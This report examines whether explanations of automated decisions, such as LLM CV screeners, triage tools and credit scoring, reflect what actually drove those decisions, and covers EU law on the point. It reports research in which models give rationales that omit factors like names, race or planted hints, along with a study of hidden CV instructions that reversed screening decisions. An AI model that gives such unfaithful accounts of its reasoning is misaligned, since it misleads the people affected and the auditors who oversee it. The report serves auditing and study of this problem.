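# Checking whether explanations of algorithmic decisions are true to how the decisions were made

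## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

Employers, lenders, hospitals and public bodies use software that scores people and often outputs reasons for the scores. An explanation is any account of why a system reached a decision about a person, such as a list of reasons, a ranking of factors or a paragraph of text. It is faithful if it reports what drove the decision. Faithfulness is separate from whether people understand the explanation, whether they find it convincing, and even whether its statements about the person are true.

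This section uses two invented systems as examples. One is a CV screener. An employer gives a job description and a candidate's CV to a language model, a program that has learned to generate text from a very large amount of it. The model answers "interview" or "reject" and writes a few sentences of reasons. A rationale is an explanation like this one, written in ordinary language by the same model that made or recommended the decision. Real screeners can return other kinds of answer. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested a yes or no, a grade from 1 to 5, a score out of 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two candidates and a ranking of four. AI screening of some kind seems to be common. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) repeats, only as an allegation, an estimate that roughly 90% of employers use it to filter and rank applicants.

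The other system is a triage tool in a hospital emergency department. A nurse enters the patient's age, complaint and vital signs. The tool assigns an urgency level from 1 (see at once) to 5 (can wait) and prints an explanation next to it.

### Forms of explanation

Suppose the triage tool is a statistical model that estimates a patient's probability of needing intensive care and converts that estimate into an urgency level. A feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the result. If the estimate for one patient is 0.62 and the average over all patients is 0.30, the attribution divides the difference of 0.32 among the inputs: heart rate +0.20, age +0.09, chest pain +0.05, normal oxygen level −0.02.

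A separate method computes these shares after the triage model has made its estimate, by running the model on many altered versions of the case. LIME, a widely used method, fits a simple model to the results and takes the shares from that. SHAP, also common, averages how much the estimate changes when each input is added to different combinations of the others. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, describe both as simple models that approximate a complicated one for cases close to the one being explained. An attribution is therefore an approximation and can be inaccurate.

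Principal reasons are a short list of the main grounds for a decision. The term comes from US consumer credit, where a lender that refuses a loan must send the applicant a notice listing them. Lenders that use machine learning can build the list from a feature attribution. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a US bank's proposed procedure for ranking possible notices of a fixed length by the average contribution of their reasons. A triage tool that printed its top two reasons would show "fast heart rate" and "age" and omit everything else, including the attribution's numbers.

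Other explanations describe a change that would have altered the result, such as "with a heart rate under 100, this patient would have been level 3." A program can find such a change by altering the inputs and rerunning the model until the level changes. The explanation is then true of the model because the program has tested the change, although other changes might also have worked. A language model can also write such an explanation without anyone testing the change. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether the changes that models proposed altered their own decisions. Larger models did better. Prompting that guided the model with a rationale led to smaller edits that were closer to what people would pick but less faithful.

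The CV screener's rationale is the easiest form of explanation to misread, because it looks like a report from inside the system but is generated text. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, outlines the process. Words go in, the model processes them as long lists of numbers, and words come out. The model writes a word or part of a word at a time, and each one depends on all the text so far. Once the screener has written "reject", it continues with words that fit after "reject" in a note about this CV. It does not have to check which parts of the CV pushed it towards "reject". Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues say in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that the explanation comes out of the same process as the prediction, without access to information about that process.

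An employer can ask for the reasons before the verdict instead. The verdict then depends partly on the written reasons, but it still depends on the CV, including the applicant's name, so the reasons can leave out something that affected the verdict.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example of a model misdescribing its own work. Researchers traced how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path of computation estimated the rough size of the sum, a parallel path worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which is a correct way to add but not the one it had used. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own methods for doing it.

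Researchers have not settled whether language models have any access to their own workings. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined two kinds of experiment that seemed to show such access. In one, a model had to predict labels that researchers had derived from its internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did just as well, so success did not require inner access. In the other, models had to notice when researchers had tampered with their internal activity, but four models often reported tampering when only the prompt was odd. Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence is insufficient. However, Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped more in predicting its behaviour than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests some access. Training may also matter. *Training Language Models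 to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models can learn to describe their internal procedures, but do not always have this ability before training.

Some tools, unlike a rationale, work from a model's internals. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one module to turn a model's internal numbers into text and another to rebuild the numbers from the text. A poor description should make the rebuilt numbers less accurate, which provides a check that the paragraph in a rejection letter lacks.

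People also give unfaithful explanations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts classic experiments from 1977 in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that demonstrably were not the causes. A human recruiter's reasons may be no more faithful than the screening software's. But it is easy to run the software afresh on the same CV under another name, while a recruiter can't reread a CV as if for the first time.

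### One CV and four properties

Daniel Hughes, an invented applicant for a job running a payroll team, has six years of payroll work and a professional certificate. His CV lists no experience of managing people. The screener answers "reject" and writes: "Strong payroll background and relevant certification. However, the candidate lacks team leadership, which is central to this role."

The system gave a rationale that Daniel and the recruiter can both understand, and it is factually correct, since what it states about Daniel matches his file. It may still not be faithful to how the screener made its decision. Someone has to run the screener again to find out, because reading the rationale carefully and checking it against the CV can't settle this.

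| Property | What a checker needs | An explanation of Daniel's rejection that fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present | The system's output | "Reject", and nothing more |
| Readable | A reader like the person concerned | "Cluster 14, 0.41, below threshold" |
| Factually correct | The CV | "Holds no payroll certificate" |
| Faithful | The system itself, to run on altered CVs | Depends on how the system behaves |

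In a counterfactual test, an auditor changes one feature of a case and runs the system again to see whether the decision changes. Suppose the auditor adds two years of leading a team of five to Daniel's CV. Over many runs, the screener still answers "reject". The auditor tries a degree and then longer experience, with the same result. The auditor then restores the original CV and changes "Daniel" to "Danielle". Over many runs, the screener answers "interview" and writes that leadership skills can develop on the job.

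Daniel does lack team leadership experience, but that did not drive his rejection. His name did, and the rationale leaves it out. A feature that changes the decision but is missing from the explanation is an unstated factor. Daniel's rationale has two separate faults, since it names a reason that made no difference and omits one that did. If the added leadership experience had also won him an interview, the rationale would have been right about leadership but still incomplete, because it omitted his name.

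The test works because a reason given for one case implies something about similar cases. If lack of leadership is why Daniel failed, then Danielle, who lacks it equally, should fail too. In an example from Mayne and colleagues that is close to the triage tool, a language model assessing patients for heart disease gives different answers for two patients whose profiles differ only in age, so a faithful explanation has to mention age. They also gave GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, a dilemma in which carrying straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to carry on, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When they swapped the sexes, it swerved, so its explanation plainly failed the test.

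An explanation can also be faithful to a decision but wrong about the facts. Suppose the screener had overlooked the certificate on page two of Daniel's CV and rejected him for lacking one. "Holds no payroll certificate" would then be false, but it would correctly report why he was rejected. That explanation would be useful to Daniel, because he could point to page two. Checking reasons against the file is therefore worth doing, but it does not test whether an explanation is faithful. In their audit of CV screening, Roy and colleagues examined whether the models' reasons were consistent with the CV and with the permissions in force, and they state that this does not establish whether an explanation represents the model's internal computation.

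Published cases resemble Daniel's. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on pairs of near-identical applications. One pair described a university applicant with a grade average of 4.00 and a score of 1130 on the SAT, a US admissions test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected Christopher Taylor, calling the score "a significant hurdle". It admitted Christina Taylor, whose application differed only in the first name and pronouns, saying the score might not fully reflect her potential. Both rationales state the score correctly. The models' answers vary somewhat from run to run, so the difference within a single pair could be chance. The evidence is that, over 1,290 applications, Gemini admitted the female versions 4.3 percentage points more often.

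An auditor should not assume the effect always runs in that direction. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries from CVs with identical work history, education and skills. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by about 1% to 3%, but the versions also differed in descriptive words such as "decisive" or "empathetic". When the descriptive words were the same, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter.

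### Plausible and faithful

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. Researchers usually credit this distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They acknowledged that the terms were older but argued that the field was confusing the two, and that this was dangerous. A follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that plausibility does not depend on whether the model was correct or the explanation faithful.

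Daniel's rationale is very plausible because it is fluent and specific, matches the file, and gives the sort of reason recruiters give. Jacovi and Goldberg explain that a text generator trained on explanations people wrote learns to produce similar ones, but this training doesn't guarantee that they reflect what drove the decision.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings of explanations measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. People cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". Explanations can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and would perform better,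 although the highlights do not reflect how the system reached its answers.

Jacovi and Goldberg think that a perfectly faithful explanation will probably never exist, since any explanation simplifies, and they want faithfulness judged by degree rather than as a yes or no. Researchers also differ on what an explanation should be faithful to. Jacovi and Goldberg write of the model's reasoning process, whereas Shanklin and colleagues write of its behaviour for a particular input. A counterfactual test examines behaviour, and an auditor who cannot see inside the model has little other evidence.

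An explanation's plausibility is no reason to think it unfaithful. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that people predicted a model's answers to altered questions more accurately when they could see its explanations. Explanations often contain real information about the system, but they can also omit factors that mattered, and how often they do so has to be measured. A reader cannot tell from the text alone whether a particular explanation has left such a factor out.

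### What an unfaithful explanation does to an appeal

Daniel contests his rejection. The letter cites a lack of team leadership, so he sends a reference from an earlier job, not listed on his CV, where he ran a small team. If the employer adds the reference to his file and runs the screener again, it still rejects him. If a member of staff instead checks the original rationale against the original CV, they find the rationale accurate and the decision stands. Everyone has acted sensibly, and no one has considered whether his name mattered. Daniel may have grounds for a discrimination complaint, but the explanation gave him no reason to suspect it.

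*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) describes the same danger in legal settings, where an unfaithful explanation can make biased or arbitrary reasoning look principled. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation to be the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there. Daniel would still have asked why if he had been given only a rejection, and Herrewijnen and colleagues likewise warn that in high-stakes settings a plausible but unfaithful explanation may mislead more than no explanation at all.

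An unfaithful explanation can also mislead people who accept a decision and try to do better next time. In another of Arcuschin and colleagues' pairs, the model QwQ-32B rejected a CV for an IT job, citing a lack of direct IT experience or technical certifications. It accepted the same CV, with neither of these added, once the CV included fluent Spanish and some translation work, which the job did not call for. An applicant who believed the stated reason might have spent months earning certificates.

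In the emergency department, the person contesting the decision may be the nurse. Suppose the tool puts a patient at level 4 and gives normal blood pressure and mild pain as its reasons. The nurse doubts the level and rechecks both. If the tool chose the level because of the patient's age, these checks don't test the actual reason, and confirming both findings may persuade the nurse that the tool was right.

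## How often rationales leave out what drove the decision

Researchers count omissions like the one in Daniel's rationale by running counterfactual tests on many cases and checking whether the written reasons mention the detail that changed the decision. In the experiments below, the share of rationales that omit it ranges from about one in ten to all of them, depending on the model, the detail and what the researchers accept as a mention.

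### Race and gender in job applications

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, ran an experiment much like Daniel's case. They varied the names on 111 real CVs from people in information technology to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate, then asked language models whether to offer an interview. They tested three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate.

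With a simple prompt, the candidate's apparent race made almost no difference to the models' decisions. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name (Meta), its location, and a description of its culture from its careers page. The three commercial models, answering only yes or no, then chose Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White candidates with the same CV. In one open-weight model, Mistral Small 24B, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. Wherever gaps appeared, they favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

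Asking the commercial models to write out their reasoning before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer therefore can't assume that making a screener give reasons will stop it from responding to names.

In the conditions where a significant gap remained, Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o read it. They found no mention of race or gender by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in the selective condition because the newer model rejected nearly everyone. They then looked at Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. Claude 4 Sonnet is a reasoning model, trained to write out long working before it answers, and earlier research had suggested that such working might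 be more faithful. Changing the apparent race or gender changed the decision for 63 CVs, but Claude 4 Sonnet didn't acknowledge either factor in its working for any of them.

Chance may explain some of those 63 changes, but it would not produce a 10-point gap in one direction. The warnings about discrimination may also have made the models less likely to mention race or gender, so a few rationales might have mentioned them if the prompt had left the warnings out.

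Karvonen and Marks also have evidence from inside the open-weight models that race and gender caused the gaps. When they neutralised the patterns in the models' internal numbers that track the two attributes, the gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting. The same edit reduced a gap that appeared even in CVs without names, between those that mentioned an alumni group of a historically Black college and those that mentioned one of a mostly White college.

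### Searching for unstated factors

Karvonen and Marks had to choose which attributes to test, race and gender, in advance. Arcuschin and colleagues automated that choice in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, the source of the Christopher and Christina Taylor pair. They ran seven models on 1,336 pairings of a CV with a job description from Karvonen and Marks's data, and on 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications.

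A program first sorts the applications into ten groups by similarity and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 and proposes features that might affect a decision, such as the applicant's gender or the formality of the writing. It doesn't see any decisions, so it can't tailor its proposals to them. It also writes instructions for adding each feature to an application, removing it, and recognising it in a rationale.

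The researchers drop any factor that the tested model already cites in more than 30% of its ordinary rationales. For each remaining factor, a language model writes two versions of each application, with and without it. Another model checks that nothing else important changed, which eliminated 42% of the candidate factors. The tested model then decides on both versions.

Suppose the factor is a female name and there are 1,000 applications, each with a female and a male version. The model gives both versions the same answer in 920 cases. In the other 80, it accepts only the female version 60 times and only the male version 20 times. If the name made no difference, these 80 should split about evenly. Under McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven is less than 1 in 10,000. The effect size is the difference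 between the two acceptance rates, (60 − 20) / 1,000, or 4 percentage points.

Testing dozens of factors will make some appear significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the permitted error rate, here 0.05, by the number of factors tested. With 50 factors, each would need a p-value of 0.001 or less. The researchers run the test on growing batches of applications and stop early once the answer is clear, which saves about a third of the cost.

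Finally, a language model reads both rationales for each of the 80 applications whose result changed, and marks the pairs in which either rationale cites the factor as a reason for the decision. If it marks more than 30% of the pairs (24 of the 80), the researchers discard the factor. Otherwise they report it as an unstated factor. An unstated factor can therefore still be cited in up to 30% of the pairs. They found that the exact threshold matters little, because models tend to cite a given factor either often or hardly ever.

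Religion was one of the factors that influenced Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions. Adding a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation changed some decisions, and the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with the same debt-to-income ratio, the model treated the ratio as a decisive problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

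The table shows the unstated factors that Arcuschin and colleagues report. In every row, the models favoured applicants who had the feature.

| Decision | Unstated factor | Models affected, of seven | Effect in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring | Female name, pronouns or similar marker | 5 | 2.8 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Name or affiliation associated with Black applicants | 5 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
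| Hiring | Spanish language ability | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loan | Female applicant | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Loan | Proficient English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Loan | Formal tone | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Loan | Minority race or ethnicity | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Loan | Minority religion | 1 | 3.7 |
| University | Female applicant | 3 | 2.6 to 6.0 |
| University | Minority race or ethnicity | 4 | 2.6 to 5.8 |

An effect of 4 points means that the factor leads to a net gain of about 4 places per 100 applicants. The study doesn't estimate what share of all rationales are incomplete. Adding up the rows wouldn't give that share, because two factors can affect the same applicant and some rows cover overlapping versions of one factor.

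The method held up fairly well in tests. The researchers gave one model secret instructions to favour or penalise certain features, and the method detected 85% of these biases. When the instructions were to state the bias openly, the method never reported it as unstated. The language model used to detect mentions matched human readers' judgments on 84% of a sample. It tended to flag mentions where people found none, so the method probably misses some unstated factors. The size of individual effects is less certain, since about a third of the reported effects have a 95% confidence interval that includes zero.

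The seventh model, Grok 4.1 Fast, wrote about demographic details much more often than the others. It mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary rationales, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In university admissions, Grok had no unstated factors, partly because of how the method defines a mention. Repeating a fact from the file doesn't count, but dismissing it as irrelevant does. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and added that it was irrelevant. If the background did affect the decision, that rationale is false, yet the method counts the factor as stated. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying effects still exist in Grok.

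They also compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with a related model without the same training in reasoning. On loan applications, the two had the same number of unstated factors, though the training had changed which factors went unmentioned.

### Planted hints

Applications are less suited to this kind of counting because a model may change its answer on a second run for no particular reason. Researchers can be more confident about the cause if they plant a hint toward a specific wrong answer and the model switches to that answer.

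Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to the prompts for reasoning problems, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their explanations didn't mention it.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic extended this work to reasoning models in 2025. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint and looked at the cases where a hint changed the answer. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not a reliable sign of completeness.

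Young extended the test to twelve open-weight reasoning models, the newest from early 2026. He gave each one 498 exam questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and in 30.3% of these cases they did not acknowledge the hint in their written reasoning. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not clearly more likely to acknowledge the hint than smaller ones.

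The kind of hint mattered about as much as the model. Models acknowledged the hint in 79.4% of cases when the prompt said that someone had obtained the answer through unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% when it attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and 35.5% when it told the model that it had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. A note in a candidate's file that a senior colleague thinks highly of them is more like the professor's opinion than a stolen answer key, so the average rate may overstate how often models would acknowledge such influences in hiring.

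These percentages also depend on how acknowledgement is judged. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, gave an acknowledgement rate of 69.7%. A second procedure, combining keyword searches with a panel of three other models, gave 82.6% for the same answers. For DeepSeek-R1, Young's figure was 74.8%, almost double that of Chen and colleagues. He attributes the difference to his more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The rise from 25% and 39% in 2025 to 69.7% in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that models have become more open.

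Young also compared the models' working with the text of their final answers, which may be all that an applicant or a nurse sees. By a rough keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of cases in their working but in only 28.6% in their final answers. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged it in 93% of cases in its working and in none of its final answers. Final answers to exam questions can be very short, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, an auditor who finds the working candid can't assume that the explanation in a rejection letter is candid too.

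A job applicant can also plant a hint by hiding an instruction to the screening software in a CV. Roy and colleagues tested such instructions on four open-weight models, along with requests from staff who had no authority to change the screening rules. They examined 2,191 comparisons in which the model's original decision went against what the attacker wanted. The attack reversed the decision in 93 of them, and in all 93 the model's justification had a new problem. In one, the model moved a candidate from reject to shortlist and now recorded an unmet requirement as met. When the decision stayed the same, a new problem appeared in 8 of 2,098 comparisons, or 0.4%.

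This consistency check works well against attacks because a successful attack tends to make the model's output contradict the file. It would not catch the fault in Daniel's rationale, and Roy and colleagues don't present it as a test of faithfulness.

### Triage and diagnosis

Language models that assign urgency levels also respond to details that should make no difference. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) used the records of a Boston emergency department to build 9,346 pairs of cases, with one male and one female version of each patient. The level changed between versions in 9.9% of pairs for GPT-4.1-Nano, the steadiest of the five models, and in 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super. Gemini 3 Flash, the only model for which they compare this with random variation, changed its level in 11.7% of swapped pairs and in 0.4% of repeated runs of identical cases, so random variation explains little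 of the effect in that model. When the swap changed DeepSeek-V3.1's answer, the woman got the less urgent level about twice as often as the man. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made four of the five models change their levels more often.

Irrelevant facts about a patient's circumstances can have a similar effect. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) added one phrase at a time to children's emergency cases, for example that the patient had no insurance. The prompt told the models to ignore such information. One general model, Qwen2.5-7B, still changed its triage level in 16% of the altered cases, compared with 5% for a version that the researchers had trained on triage cases. The ten models in this study returned only a level, so there were no rationales to check.

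These figures show how often a triage rationale could omit something that drove the decision, but not how often it does. The closest evidence on actual omissions comes from medical exam questions, which describe a patient and offer a fixed set of answers. Triage is a different task, and a model may be better or worse at explaining an urgency level than an exam answer.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 such questions. When the researchers added a line saying that a wrong option was correct, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude's explanations acknowledged the hint 51% of the time, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. The researchers detected acknowledgements by matching phrases, which can miss subtle ones. Claude's greater openness didn't make it more resistant,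 as it followed 80% of the wrong hints.

This study and another also tested for the other fault in Daniel's rationale, a stated reason that made no difference. Afolabi and colleagues had each model support its answer with up to five steps, each quoting words from the question. They then blanked out the words quoted in one step at a time and asked the question again. This changed the answer for only about 10% of the steps.

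Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with 150 questions and six models, including two that specialise in medicine. Each model cited clinical concepts as the basis for its answer, and the researchers deleted them from the question one by one. In one case, GPT-4o-mini diagnosed a genetic syndrome in a newborn, citing the baby's facial features and a heart defect. Its answer stayed the same when the researchers deleted the facial features but changed when they deleted the heart defect. Across all models, deleting a cited concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time, and the rate was lowest for symptoms, at 19.2%.

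The other 76.7% of concepts may still have played a part. If a patient has two findings that each point to the same diagnosis, deleting either one leaves the answer unchanged, although the model may have used both. Afolabi and colleagues accept that, for this kind of reason, removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on the influence of the stated reasons. A clear-cut case with plenty of evidence will therefore look worse on this test than a borderline one.

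Bolla and colleagues found that concepts cited for correct answers passed the test less often (21.2%) than concepts cited for wrong answers (39.8%). Models that gave the same answer every time also scored lower. The researchers suspect that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. But the same problem applies here, since an unsure model is liable to change its answer no matter what is deleted, and this alone could produce the pattern. The result still shows that measuring a model's accuracy and consistency can't replace testing the reasons it gives.

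### What the rates depend on

Every rate above depends on which details the researchers chose to change. Arcuschin and colleagues can only find factors that a language model proposes, and their method is deliberately cautious, so it misses small effects. Decisions can also depend on factors that few people would think to look for in a rationale. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, rewrote synthetic CVs without changing the qualifications. They turned bullet points into paragraphs, polished the prose, added padding, or scrambled the layout as faulty document conversion might. Six small open-weight models scored each CV separately. When the researchers compared two candidates' scores, these changes altered the result in 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons, depending on the model.

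In some of those comparisons, Chen and Xiao had made the candidates equally strong, so a tiny difference in score was enough to change the result. They did not examine rationales, but the use of paragraphs instead of bullet points is unlikely to appear in a rationale for rejecting a candidate. An auditor who varied only the names on CVs could therefore find nothing missing from a screener's rationales, even if layout strongly affected its decisions.

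The rates also depend on the model version. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026 on about 24,000 pairs of profiles that differed only in a Black or White name. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White names by 2.1 points. The later ones either favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, or showed no significant gap. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. The models answered with a single word, so the study has no rationales to check, but it affects how to read studies that do. A rationale should not cite a name that had no effect on the decision, so a finding that one version's rationales omit the effect of names may not apply to its replacement.

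The hiring studies by Karvonen and Marks and by Arcuschin and colleagues examined rationales from 2024 and 2025 models, and Young's hint tests included models up to early 2026. None of these experiments covers the strongest models available in late 2026, and the mixed results so far give little basis for guessing whether those models' rationales leave out more or less.

The case files also differ from real ones. Arcuschin and colleagues used synthetic loan and university applications. Karvonen and Marks used real CVs but mostly without detailed job descriptions. A hint that names the answer is also a much more direct influence than most of what a real file contains, and may be easier for a model to notice and report.

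The largest limitation of this evidence is that the researchers sent their own prompts to general-purpose models rather than testing the products that organisations buy. A commercial screener adds its vendor's instructions, the employer's criteria and software that extracts text from CVs, and it may show the recruiter only a shortened version of what the model wrote. Karvonen and Marks found that a description of the company or a limit on the number of interviews could by itself make a gap appear or disappear. Results for the underlying model therefore don't show how a vendor's product behaves. To find out how often its screener's rationales omit something important, an employer has to test that screener with its own prompts and files.

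## Which laws require an explanation to be true, and who may check it

EU data protection law and the US rules on consumer credit both require an explanation to match how the decision was actually made. Neither expressly requires anyone to test whether it does, so an explanation can break the law without anyone noticing. An employer can still test its screener's rationales for faithfulness whenever it likes.

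### A refused contract in Vienna

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The leading judgment on those words is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, which answers national courts' questions about what EU law means.

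The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the Court calls CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated her not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more.

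The company had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that she couldn't understand from this how the company had arrived at the score. The court held that the company had infringed the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information or, at least, by failing to justify withholding it.

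After CK won, the company gave her no new information. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, nevertheless decided that the company had already done enough. CK challenged that decision in the Vienna Administrative Court, which then had to work out exactly what the company should tell her.

The information CK received, including her score, showed very good credit standing, but she was refused on an assessment that she couldn't afford 10 euros a month. The Vienna court saw a "manifest contradiction" between the two and doubted whether the information was accurate, according to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Richard de la Tour, 2024), an opinion written to advise the Court of Justice before it ruled.

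An expert appointed by the Vienna court listed the minimum that CK should receive. The list included the personal data the company had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex. It also included the mathematical formula behind the score, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value (for instance, if everyone aged 30 to 39 gets the same points).

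All of this would explain the score, but CK would still be unable to check the explanation. So the expert proposed that the company also supply a list of scores from the six months before and the six months after CK's, all calculated by the same rule. Richard de la Tour describes the request slightly differently, as one for full, unanonymised information on at least 25 comparable cases from about the same time.

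An invented example shows how such a list would work. Suppose the company discloses that it averages points for age, address and sex, so CK's 90, 80 and 70 points give her a score of 80. The company could have made up a rule to fit her score, but if CK also has the data and scores of 25 other people, she can apply the disclosed rule to each of them. If the rule gives 75 for a customer whom the company scored at 40, the company used some other rule.

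Recomputing a score by hand from a disclosed rule differs from a counterfactual test because nobody runs the system again. The rule must be exact enough to allow this, and a language model that screens CVs has no such rule to disclose. A list of other applicants' results might reveal a pattern, but it wouldn't establish why the screener rejected Daniel.

In question 3(a), the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether information is "meaningful" only if the person can determine that it is accurate, in other words "whether the automatic decision specifically requested was actually based on the information provided", which is a question about faithfulness. The Vienna court argued that the right would be useless without a way to check, since any company could give out incorrect information.

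### What the Court of Justice answered

The Court of Justice considered question 3(a) together with two others on what the information must contain and whether it must be good enough for the person to contest the decision. It held that a person can require the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using that person's data to reach the result.

The Court based part of its reasoning on the wording of the GDPR in different languages. The words used for "meaningful" are closer in some versions to "useful", in others to "relevant" or "important", and the Court treated these senses as complementary. The English version has "logic", where the Czech has a word for procedure and the Polish a word for principles.

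The Court's argument from the purpose of the right is stronger. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right to express their point of view on certain fully automated decisions and to contest them. The Court reasoned that these rights can't fully protect people who contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. Daniel's appeal failed in this way, because he sent evidence about leadership when his name had driven the decision.

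The word "actually" means that the explanation must be true, so a company that describes a sensible procedure it didn't use hasn't complied. The Court applied this standard to the contradiction in CK's case. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the equal-weighting result the company had sent her, the company had to explain how it had reached the assessment it used. If the problem was only that the company had never sent her that assessment, she could obtain it through her ordinary right of access to her data.

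The Court also ruled that the explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough on its own. A company can't refuse to explain on the ground that its system is complicated. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. For profiling like that done on CK, the Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

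An explanation of that kind is close to the result of a counterfactual test. To give one truthfully, a company has to run its model on altered data or otherwise calculate the effect. If Daniel's employer did this honestly, it would have to tell him that a different first name would have changed the result, even though leadership experience would not. But the Court offered this only as one form of explanation the Vienna court could accept. It didn't require companies to use this form or to keep evidence that their statements are true.

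The Court did not give CK a right to verify the explanation herself. It had reworded the questions to ask whether she could demand an "exhaustive explanation", but it left "exhaustive" out of its answer. It discussed checking for accuracy only in relation to her personal data, which she can already inspect and check under the ordinary right of access. The Vienna court had asked whether CK must be able to find out if the decision was based on the explanation, and the Court did not answer that question separately.

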